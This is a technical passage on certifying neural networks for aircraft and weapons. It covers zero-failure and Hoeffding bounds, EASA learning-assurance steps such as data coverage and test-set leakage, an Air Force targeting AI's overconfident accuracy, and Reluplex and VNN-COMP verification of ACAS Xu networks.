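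Developers also have to convert the limit into the unit the test counts. If flights last two hours on average and the landing aid works once per flight, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour becomes 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing, and the test needs 1.5 billion landings without a failure. ACAS Xu gives about 3,600 advisories an hour, so if any single wrong advisory could be catastrophic, the probability of error per advisory must be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. The eighteen Florida approaches with Daedalean's camera system could support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 15% per approach at best, even if all of them counted as successes.

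### When the bound holds

The formula requires that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the real operating conditions, and that the system does not change. Testers can easily break any of these requirements without noticing.

A camera that takes ten images a second records 600 in a one-minute approach, but these are far from 600 independent trials. The images share the same runway, weather and lens, and a smear that hides the runway in the first image will probably hide it in the rest. It is better to count each approach as one trial, though twenty approaches on the same afternoon are still not fully independent because the sunlight is similar.

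A test sample drawn from the operating conditions should include each condition about as often as it occurs in service. Suppose 5% of real approaches take place in rain at night. A representative sample of 300 then contains about 15 of them, and 15 approaches without a failure only support the claim that the failure rate in those conditions is below 18%. The claim that the overall rate is below 1% is still correct, but a pilot who flies mostly on rainy nights can't rely on it.

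Any change to the system restarts the count of test hours, because a network retrained to fix a failure has different weights and possibly different errors. Daniels and Tudor make the same point about ordinary software, arguing that 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures that the team has since fixed.

Daniels and Tudor also doubt that software can satisfy these conditions, because most programs carry information from one run to the next. In one of their examples, a counter works correctly 65,535 times, then wraps round to zero and the program fails. In another, a program that mishandles leap days starts on 1 March 2016 and runs for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. A network with frozen weights that processes each image separately carries nothing over, so it fits the formula better than much ordinary code. But the software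 around it may track the runway from image to image, and ACAS Xu takes its own previous advisory as an input. Daniels and Tudor's other objection, that the environment keeps changing in subtle ways, applies more strongly to a network, because its behaviour depends on what its training images happened to contain.

### The case against testing for very low rates

Two papers from 1993 made the standard argument that tests cannot establish failure rates like 10⁻⁹. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, begins with the direct approach of running copies of a system until one fails. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would still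 take an average of 114 years.

Butler and Finelli then examined reliability growth models, which use the falling failure rate during debugging to predict the rate after the latest repair. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed six bugs. They extended this trend to the rate that the ten-hour mission required. The programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly.

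Combining several separately written programs does not avoid the problem, because the calculation then depends on how often they fail together, and that rate is just as small and hard to measure. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods, which start from a stated belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. An observer who begins with no useful knowledge and sees t hours without a failure should expect a 50% chance of another t hours without one. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing first. Stronger starting beliefs reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mainly on those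 beliefs. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours essentially has to believe that before testing starts.

A program might already be good enough for an airliner, but nobody could know this from tests before the aircraft entered service. Neither paper shows that software fails too often. The arithmetic still holds, so any reply has to bring in evidence from outside the tests or relax the failure rate that the software must meet.

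### Replies

The obvious outside evidence is a developer's record. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer started with no opinion about the method, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is reassuring but leaves an 8% chance of failure, far above one in a billion. "Success" must also mean that each earlier system reached the required failure rate, which few developers can show.

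Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and argued that careful development and proof are mainly evidence that a program contains no dangerous fault. They called the chance that a program has no such fault its "probability of perfection". This is useful because a program with no dangerous fault will never fail dangerously, however long it runs.

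Conservative Bayesian methods combine this belief with a test, and assume the worst about whatever the assessor doesn't know. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a program is perfect and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. After n clean hours, the most damaging possibility is a failure rate of about 1/n, since a much higher rate would probably have shown up and a much lower one would do less harm. A fault at that rate escapes notice with probability 1/e, or about 0.37. The chance of failure in the next hour is then at most about:

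0.01 × 0.37 × 1/n = 0.0037/n

For this figure to reach 10⁻⁹, the program needs 3.7 million failure-free hours, whereas an observer with no prior knowledge would need about a billion. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying continuously could log 3.7 million hours in just over four years.

The saving depends entirely on the 99% confidence. That confidence may be reasonable for a short program with a proof, or for a network that engineers have compared with a complete table. It isn't reasonable for a runway detector that already makes mistakes on its test images, so the method is least useful for systems like this, which need it most.

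Simulation can shorten long tests. Butler and Finelli accepted this for slow systems, calculating that one that receives a single input a day, and that testers can check in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Faster computers have extended this to more systems, and running 3 billion simulated encounters is now practical. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that the uncertainty then lies in the simulator and in the program that decides whether each answer was right. If the simulator renders fog poorly, for example, a billion runs without a failure are little evidence that the system works in fog.

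Designers can also require less of the software by adding other protection. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* considers this option because testing cannot show failure rates low enough for avionics. Draft British nuclear guidance from 1991, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so plants had to add separate protection. In aircraft, redundancy and runtime monitors can provide this protection. Christensen and colleagues combine a collision-avoidance network with a small table that corrects its errors at grid points, so that together they match the full table at every grid point. Those points need no statistical testing, but the aircraft will also meet conditions between them.

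Some engineers conclude that it is best not to quantify software reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini complained that people had used their argument to defend that view. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This seems right for learned functions. A failure bound of 1% or 0.01% per approach is achievable and informative, as long as nobody presents it as support for 10⁻⁹.

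### The Hoeffding proposal

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose to certify neural networks to a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ by sampling, without looking inside the network. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. The developer then takes a set of images that the network classifies correctly and disturbs each one at random many times. For each disturbed version, software records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to each image's scores and uses the curve to estimate the probability that a disturbance would cause an error. It then averages these probabilities over all images and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The network passes if the total is no higher than the acceptable probability.

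Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent results that each lie between 0 and 1. The chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most:

e^(−2nt²)

Levy and Perl say a developer can use this to calculate the sample size in advance for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. Setting the expression to 0.01 and t to 10⁻⁹ gives n = 4.6/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Under the zero-failure bound, the same claim requires about 4.6 × 10⁹ trials.

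| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials, zero-failure bound at 99% | Samples, Hoeffding at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 23,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality covers any results between 0 and 1, including ones that vary as much as coin tosses. Halving the margin of error for an average of coin tosses takes four times as many tosses. Rare failures vary far less, since almost every result is the same if one trial in a billion fails. The zero-failure bound takes this into account, so halving the claimed rate only doubles the number of trials. For a claimed rate t, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1/(2t) times as many trials as the zero-failure bound, which is 50 times as many for 1% and 500 million times as many for 10⁻⁹.

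Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative and may reject networks that are safe enough. A developer could avoid most of the testing by disturbing each image once, recording a pass or a fail, and using the zero-failure bound. That would still take 4.6 billion independent images from real operating conditions, which nobody is likely to collect. The Hoeffding figure is also a minimum, because a margin of 10⁻⁹ equals the entire allowed failure rate, so a network could pass only if its measured failure rate were zero.

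Other problems would remain at any sample size. The procedure starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so if a detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred on undisturbed images, those misses never enter the calculation. The certificate therefore covers resistance to disturbance, not the overall failure rate. The bell curve is also a weak point, because an error probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, and a check on a few thousand scores can't show whether the curve still fits that far out. In earlier tests on small ACAS Xu networks, the method came within 1% of exact counts, which is good accuracy for common errors but little help in distinguishing an error rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

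The proposal's first stage is its more useful part. It requires an authority to publish the failure rate it will accept before anyone runs the test, so a developer can't choose the limit after seeing the results.

### Military targets

Military requirements often set a probability of failure per engagement, such as a 5% chance of missing an incoming missile. This measure suits a system that acts only on demand, and it keeps the number of trials practical. Sixty trials without a failure support a claimed failure rate of 5%, and 300 support 1%.

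The limits are looser partly because doing nothing is also dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because defending against an enemy takes sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs that protect against a system's own faults. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 missile attacks would hit an undefended ship. A defence with a 5% chance of failing against any missile, whether or not it would have hit, reduces the hits to two. The crew is much safer with this defence, even though no airline could accept its failure rate.

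This reasoning covers only people who benefit from the system. Soldiers who rely on a target-recognition aid accept the risk of a missed vehicle in exchange for its help, but civilians never accepted the risk of a wrong "target" label. The two errors need separate limits, and the limit on wrong attacks should account for the number of engagements. At a rate of 1%, 1,000 engagements would include about ten attacks on the wrong object.

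An enemy can also undermine the zero-failure bound, which assumes that conditions arise about as often in service as they did in the test. An enemy who exploits a weakness, such as difficulty with netting, makes the hard cases more common. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate for this reason, treating failures as random events. For a weapon, 300 trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1% only against the mix of decoys, camouflage and jamming used in the test.

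## Collecting data and training the model

The failure bounds in the previous section hold only if the test data resemble data from real operation and were not used to build the model. Learning assurance is meant to provide evidence of both. It also covers how the developer labels the data, trains the model and installs it on the aircraft, because a mistake at any of these steps can produce a model that scores well in tests but fails in service.

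### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. They work down one side from aircraft requirements to code, then up the other as they test the code, the systems and the aircraft. For learned functions, EASA adds another V, making a W. The added V runs from data requirements to a trained and tested model. The other V covers putting that model into software or hardware and testing it there.

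The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, from the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee on AI, uses the same W-shaped process. It groups the model and the data processing around it into a "machine learning constituent". For the runway detector, this would include any code that resizes or brightens the camera image, since a fault there can cause detection errors. The first version covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation, at DAL C or below. It leaves out information security and human factors. EASA's 2024 guidance also excludes models that keep learning in service.

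The table summarises the main evidence that EASA expects from each step.

| Step | Evidence the developer must keep |
|---|---|
| Data requirements | Required accuracy, resolution, origin and coverage of the data, with an expert review |
| Collection | The source of each data set and every later change to it, in enough detail to repeat the work |
| Labelling | Written labelling rules and checks of the labels against them |
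| Splitting | Proof that the test set is independent of the data used in training |
| Training | The model's design and settings, its error curves and its validation scores |
| Model verification | Test scores, an analysis of errors and a bound on performance with new data |
| Conversion | Every change to the trained model and its effect on behaviour |
| Onboard verification | Test scores on the aircraft's hardware, with an explanation of any difference |

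Developers usually repeat these steps. They may collect more images after a poor test score, so they must keep numbered versions of the data, the tools and the model. Otherwise, an investigator could not tell which images were used to train the network on a particular aircraft.

### What the data must cover

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* describes how the parameters and ranges of the operational design domain (ODD) become requirements for the data, and later the standard for checking whether the developer has met those requirements.

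A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the ODD. It is representative if each condition appears about as often as it does in service. A developer has to check both, as the runway images in LARD 2.0 show. Bougacha and colleagues placed the simulated aircraft at random, with every value in the permitted ranges equally likely, so five kilometres from the runway a bank of 25 degrees is as common in the images as level flight. These images are good for finding weak spots across the whole range, but a detector's score on them does not measure its failure rate on real approaches, where pilots mostly keep the wings near level. The image generator also accepts recorded flight paths, which could supply more realistic proportions.

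Cleaning the data can introduce new gaps. Bougacha and colleagues planned to collect about 30,000 images from each of five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators. They kept about 110,000 of these 150,000 after discarding faulty images, such as views with the camera inside a hillside and runways with missing markings. They had already cut their list of 300 busy airports to 260 because some satellite images were too poor. These exclusions were sensible, but hillside errors are probably more common at mountain airports, so the remaining images may under-represent approaches over high ground. For this reason, EASA lists removing supposed outliers as a possible source of error.

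### Measuring completeness and representativeness

The simplest check of completeness counts the examples in every combination of conditions. The earlier example had five parameters with four bands each, which makes 1,024 combinations, too many for 600 approaches to fill. At the end of the process, EASA asks for a less demanding evaluation of the model that covers every pair of parameters. Five parameters form ten pairs with 16 combinations of bands each, or 160 in total. A set of 600 approaches could cover all 160, and the check would reveal that nobody had recorded rain at night. It could still miss the absence of rain at night on a runway with worn markings, which combines three parameters.

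For representativeness, EASA suggests standard statistical tests. Suppose that 5% of real approaches take place in rain at night. Among 600 recorded approaches there should be about 30, but the developer finds only 12. The chi-square test squares each difference between the actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

(12 − 30)²/30 + (588 − 570)²/570 ≈ 11.4

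A representative sample would exceed 3.8 only about one time in twenty, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortage. The test works only if the developer knows the true figure of 5%. EASA acknowledges that reliable data on how often conditions occur is hard to get.

Images are harder to check for gaps than a list of weather conditions, because nobody can list every background a runway might have. Principal component analysis reduces each image to two or three numbers that can be plotted, and an empty area on the plot may mean that examples are missing. Entropy, which measures the variety in the data, can help identify complicated regions with too few examples. Other methods compare whole data sets, for instance to check whether the test images resemble the training images.

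EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out how well such methods work. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried them on three tasks: avoiding collisions between aircraft (ACAS Xu), finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and transcribing air traffic controllers' speech. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identified more than fifteen factors that affect a dataset's completeness and representativeness, including model design, labelling and the balance between common and rare cases.

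The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but not about processed speech recordings. None could separate the effects of even a few of the factors. An empty area on a plot might mean that the developer never recorded a condition, filtered it out or recorded one that never occurs in service. The MLEAP Consortium concluded that no single method is enough and that experts still have to interpret the results. It recommends planning the data from the ODD, then using the trained model's errors to find what the plan missed.

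An authority therefore can't set a pass mark for data completeness as it can for a failure rate. It has to judge an argument that the data are good enough, and two competent experts may disagree.

### What synthetic images add

Flying a camera through every combination of weather and light would be expensive and sometimes dangerous. A flight simulator can produce the same views cheaply and place the labels exactly, but a network trained on simulated images may perform worse on real ones.

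Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*. They had real images of 27 US airports, taken from an aircraft during landings. They trained detectors on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 of these airports, on 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, or on both. They then tested every detector on 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from the other eight airports. No detector had been trained on real night images.

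The scores below are average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Half of the simulated images in this comparison were day scenes and half were night scenes.

| Training images | Score on real day images | Score on real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with alignment | 67.5 | 43.8 |

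Alignment adds a penalty during training that pushes the network to represent real and simulated runways in the same way. It improved the result by less than one point over simply mixing real and simulated images, which is too little to rely on with 200 test images from eight airports.

The gain at night is much larger and more convincing. Simulated night images almost tripled the score of the detector trained only on real daytime images. But every detector trained on simulated night images still scored at least 14 points lower at night than by day, and the mixed ones scored more than 20 points lower. Chigot and colleagues did not train a detector on real night images, so it's unclear how much of this gap comes from the simulation and how much from the difficulty of the task.

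Training on real and simulated images gave nearly equal daytime scores, but the simulated set had ten times as many images and covered ten times as many airports, so the scores do not show that a simulated image is as useful as a real one. All the detectors had started from a network trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so even the "simulated only" detector had learned from real images. EASA requires developers who reuse a trained model in this way to assess whether its original purpose, data and documentation suit the new use.

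A detector trained on simulated images may score poorly on real images from new airports because the airports are new or because the images are real. *LARD* (2023), the first version of the runway data set, has a separate test for each cause. One test uses simulated images of runways the detector has never seen, and the other uses real footage of runways it has seen only in simulation. A developer can run both to find out whether to add more airports or more realistic images.

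Simulated images can't reveal a problem that the simulator's designers left out. If the simulator does not reproduce how a wet lens smears runway lights, even a million simulated night landings will not show it. EASA therefore wants test sets to consist of real data where possible, with synthetic data for cases such as flight at or beyond the aircraft's limits. It makes an exception for networks that copy an existing model. This may cover the ACAS Xu networks, since the table they imitate supplies the correct answers.

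### The Air Force targeting test

Military developers often have plenty of the wrong kind of data. A force may hold years of overhead drone and satellite images of a missile launcher but hardly any from other angles. Makers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph more of an adversary's missiles.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental targeting program that performed poorly on data from a new sensor. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to the original account, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*,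 Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90%.

A user who believed those scores would expect about 10 errors in every 100 answers and get 75. Simpson considered this false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the training data for it. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", which makes the figure sound like a result from the field. In the original account, it came from a test that changed the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all at once, so it is unclear which change lowered accuracy the most. Simpson also gave no sample size and did not explain what counted as a correct answer, so the 25% can't be treated as the accuracy of target recognition in general.

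The experiment is much better evidence about scores obtained outside the training conditions. Written data requirements would have named the sensor and the angle, and checking the overhead images against them would have shown that those images lay outside the operational design domain (ODD), though it would not have supplied the missing images. Defense One reports that synthetic images are increasingly used to fill such gaps, but the runway results suggest that they would recover only part of the lost performance.

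The Air Force does not appear to have published a repeat of the test with better data. In a later response, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force official Luke Cropsey argues for limiting AI to narrow uses in which operators have a good idea of what the result should look like. This would help operators catch a wildly wrong answer, but it would help less when the program reports a missile at a plausible site and they have no other view of it.

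### Labelling

A detector learns from its labels, including any mistakes in them, so the developer has to write labelling rules before anyone starts labelling. For the runway detector, the rules should specify whether the box includes the paved strip before the landing threshold and how to label a runway that is half covered by cloud.

Automatic labelling saves time but introduces errors. Chigot and colleagues calculated the runway boxes on their real images from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway. They warn that poor calibration can shift a box, and that a label may mark a runway hidden by cloud. Training on such an image rewards the detector for reporting a runway that isn't visible.

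Bougacha and colleagues found that a public database of runway corners was usually wrong by a few metres, and that the same runway could lie in slightly different places in each image source. To correct this, they took images with a virtual camera placed directly above each threshold and removed the bad ones by hand. They then used a small detector, trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures, to find the threshold markings and convert them into coordinates. This gives each source its own accurate set of corners, but a mistake in one corner affects the label on every image of that runway from that source.

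A labelling error of a few metres can change a detector's score considerably. Suppose the label on a runway 30 metres wide is 3 metres too far to one side, and the detector draws a perfect box. The two boxes share 27 metres of width and together cover 33, so their overlap is about 0.82. Under a rule that requires at least 0.85, the perfect box counts as an error. Some of the gap between simulated and real runway scores may therefore come from worse labels on the real images.

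### Keeping the test set separate

Developers divide their data into three sets. They fit the model's weights to the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and keep the test set for measuring the chosen model. If information from the test set reaches the model earlier, which engineers call leakage, the score will be too high.

Leakage happens easily with video because consecutive images are nearly identical. Suppose the developer of the runway detector has 360,000 images from 600 one-minute approaches, recorded at ten images a second, and a program randomly assigns 80% of them to training and 20% to testing. For a typical test image, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) that the image just before or just after it is in the training set. The aircraft moves about 7.5 metres between two images. From 3 kilometres away, this changes the width of a 60-metre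 runway in the image by less than a tenth of a pixel. The test therefore mainly measures how well the detector recognises scenes it was trained on.

In a hypothetical case, the detector misses 1% of the runways in scenes it has trained on and 10% at new airports. Testing with the random split would give a miss rate of about 1%, a tenth of the rate at new airports. Adding more images from the same flights would make this figure look more precise without correcting it.

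A developer can avoid testing a model on images nearly identical to its training images by splitting the data by flight, or better, by airport. Chigot and colleagues tested only on airports that were absent from every training set, partly because their real images of each airport were so similar. Bougacha and colleagues also reserved about half their airports for testing. This matters even more for their data because they rendered the same view from several sources, so a random split could have put the Google Earth version in the training set and the Bing Maps version in the test set.

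EASA's wording allows this mistake. EASA asks the developer to allocate the test set independently, but explains this as having "no common data point" with the other sets. Neighbouring video images are different data points, so a developer could split them randomly between the sets and still meet the rule as written. A better rule would specify which data must stay in the same set, such as all images from one flight or airport or, for a target-recognition aid, all images of one vehicle.

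Leakage can also happen when a developer reuses a test set. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 300 images, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. Each version should fail on about 15 images, but the luckiest will typically fail on only about 8. A developer who reports that version's score will claim a failure rate of about 2.7%. EASA warns that going back to change the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one.

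### Training and checking the model

EASA asks the developer to fix the design of the model, the training method and the target scores before the formal training run. The developer must also show that repeating the training gives a similar model. If small changes in the data or the random starting weights produce very different networks, one good result may be due to chance.

Rare cases need attention because a network can do badly on them and still have a low average error. Developers often add more examples of these cases or penalise errors on them more heavily. The MLEAP Consortium tried both methods on ACAS Xu and found no clear improvement in generalisation, although they may have made the model more stable.

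EASA also wants a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error on its training data and its error in service. One classic formula, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is:

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns this type of model can fit. Suppose d is 11,000, the number of weights in one ACAS Xu network. With a million examples and δ at 5%, the bound is 0.24, so a network with a 1% error in training could have an error of up to 25% in service. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.4 billion examples, and image detectors usually have millions of weights.

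Newer formulas can give tighter bounds. The MLEAP Consortium obtained precise results with several of them for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. EASA therefore accepts bounds that come from a large test set and do not depend on the size of the model. One of these is the zero-failure bound from the previous section, which applies to a network of any size if its conditions hold. For large networks, most of the evidence on generalisation therefore comes from the test set, and leakage between the training and test data would undermine that evidence.

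### Moving the model to the aircraft

The trained model usually can't run on an aircraft in its original form. Engineers remove the parts that only training needs, convert the file to a format the onboard computer accepts and often store the weights with less precision. For example, rounding weights between −1 and 1 to 256 evenly spaced levels turns 0.1234 into 0.125. Together, these tiny changes could lower a runway's confidence score from 0.501 to 0.499, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would then discard the box.

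EASA separates conversions that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, within a tolerance set in advance, from those that alter it. If a conversion alters the behaviour, the developer has to verify the model again. The developer then runs the converted model on the test set and explains any difference from the original scores. The developer should compare the outputs image by image, not just the average scores, because both versions might miss ten runways out of 1,000 but miss different ones.

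Testing continues on the actual hardware, and then with the real camera and the other systems connected. The model must also finish its calculation in time, because the aircraft is moving and a box that arrives two seconds late no longer marks where the runway is. Conventional standards cover much of this work, but EASA says graphics processors need new guidance because their timing can be hard to predict. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers have to test the assembled system to confirm that the installed model matches the trained one, because checking individual pieces of software or hardware isn't enough. Any later change of hardware requires a new assessment.

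Bezzecchi and colleagues report a broader FAA concern that the draft standard concentrates on the development process and not enough on the finished model. The FAA wants developers to measure properties of the installed system, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the ODD. These measurements are essential because a developer can follow every step of the process and still produce a poor detector. But they can't replace records of the process, because an inspector who has only the finished model and its score can't tell whether test images leaked into training and inflated the score.

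## Checking the trained network by proof and by stress tests

Testing checks a network only on the inputs in the test set. Formal verification proves mathematically that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Researchers can now produce such proofs within minutes for the small ACAS Xu networks. They can prove much less about a runway detector because nobody can state its most important property mathematically, so its developers rely mainly on stress tests.

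### A safety property for ACAS Xu

Two of the seven ACAS Xu inputs determine which of the 45 networks to use: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The chosen network takes in the other five:

| Symbol | Input | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading | radians |
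| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the drone's | radians |
| v_own | Speed of the drone | feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | feet per second |

The network scores all five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. A "weak" turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a "strong" turn is 3.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that these networks should have. The third is that if an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The conditions are:

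1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800

−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06

ψ ≥ 3.10

v_own ≥ 980

v_int ≥ 960

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of 3.14 radians means exactly opposite directions. For every input that meets these conditions, at least one turn must score lower than "clear of conflict".

A verification program looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions but gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If the program shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

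### A proof by hand

The difficulty comes from the units inside the network. Each one is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. An invented network with two of these units, and one input x between −1 and 1, is small enough to check by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2. The quick method bounds each unit separately. Since h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 1.5, y is at most 2.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It combines the value of h₁ at x = 1 with the value of h₂ at x = −1, and x can't be both at once.

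Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer. Each unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off, giving zero:

| h₁ | h₂ | Range of x | Formula for y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 to 0.5 | x + 0.5 − x | 0.5 |
| On | Off | 0.5 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | 0.5 − x | 1.5 |
| Off | Off | None | None | None |

The last case is impossible, because x would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5. In each of the other cases, y changes linearly with x, so its highest value is at one end of the range. The overall maximum is 1.5, which proves the property.

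A stricter property, that y never exceeds 1.2, is false because y is 1.5 at x = −1, the counterexample in the third row. A tester who tried only −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 would have seen no value above 1 and might have accepted the property.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying such networks is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every network. Their program, Reluplex, is practical because it avoids most of the splits into separate cases.

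Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and at first doesn't require the pair to fit the ReLU function. It then repairs broken limits and mismatched pairs one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after working on the same pair five times. It also narrows the range of each variable as it runs, and a unit whose sum can only be positive, or only negative, needs no split. Often, only about a tenth of the units had to be split.

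| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 |
| 3. No "clear of conflict" with an intruder ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved on all |
| 4. No "clear of conflict" with a slower intruder ahead and moving away | 42 | Proved on all |
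| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The right advisory throughout one region | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer |
| 8. After "weak left" with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, because the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. But they judged the 35 refutations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has already advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. Property 2 was stricter than the system needed. Engineers therefore have to examine each counterexample to determine whether the network or the property is at fault.

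Katz and colleagues also checked how far they could shift all five inputs without changing the advisory. They tested five arbitrary points in a single network. A shift of 0.05 in the network's scaled inputs could change the advisory around two of the points, while even a shift of 0.1 could not change it around the other three. A single tolerance for sensor error would therefore be too generous in some situations and too strict in others.

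### Faster proofs and their errors

Reluplex needed 4.6 days of computing for the 41 proofs of property 1, or about 2.7 hours each. Programs have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. The queries included the five that Reluplex had left unanswered, and 35 of the refutations are the acceptable ones for property 2. One of the three programs, Vibecheck, came second overall in the competition. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

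The leading programs calculate bounds layer by layer on graphics processors and split cases where the bounds are too loose. They can still give wrong answers, because computers round numbers and the mathematics usually doesn't account for this. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number of answers they counted as incorrect in the main track rose from 62 to 495. If engineers round a network's weights for the onboard computer, the rounded network is a different function and needs its own proof.

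A false claim of proof is harder to spot than a false counterexample. The competition penalises a false claim of proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and reports that a property holds if that range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that they can be wrong, yet SobolBox received credit for 115 of them on ACAS Xu. An authority should therefore ask for a proof that a separate program can check step by step, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

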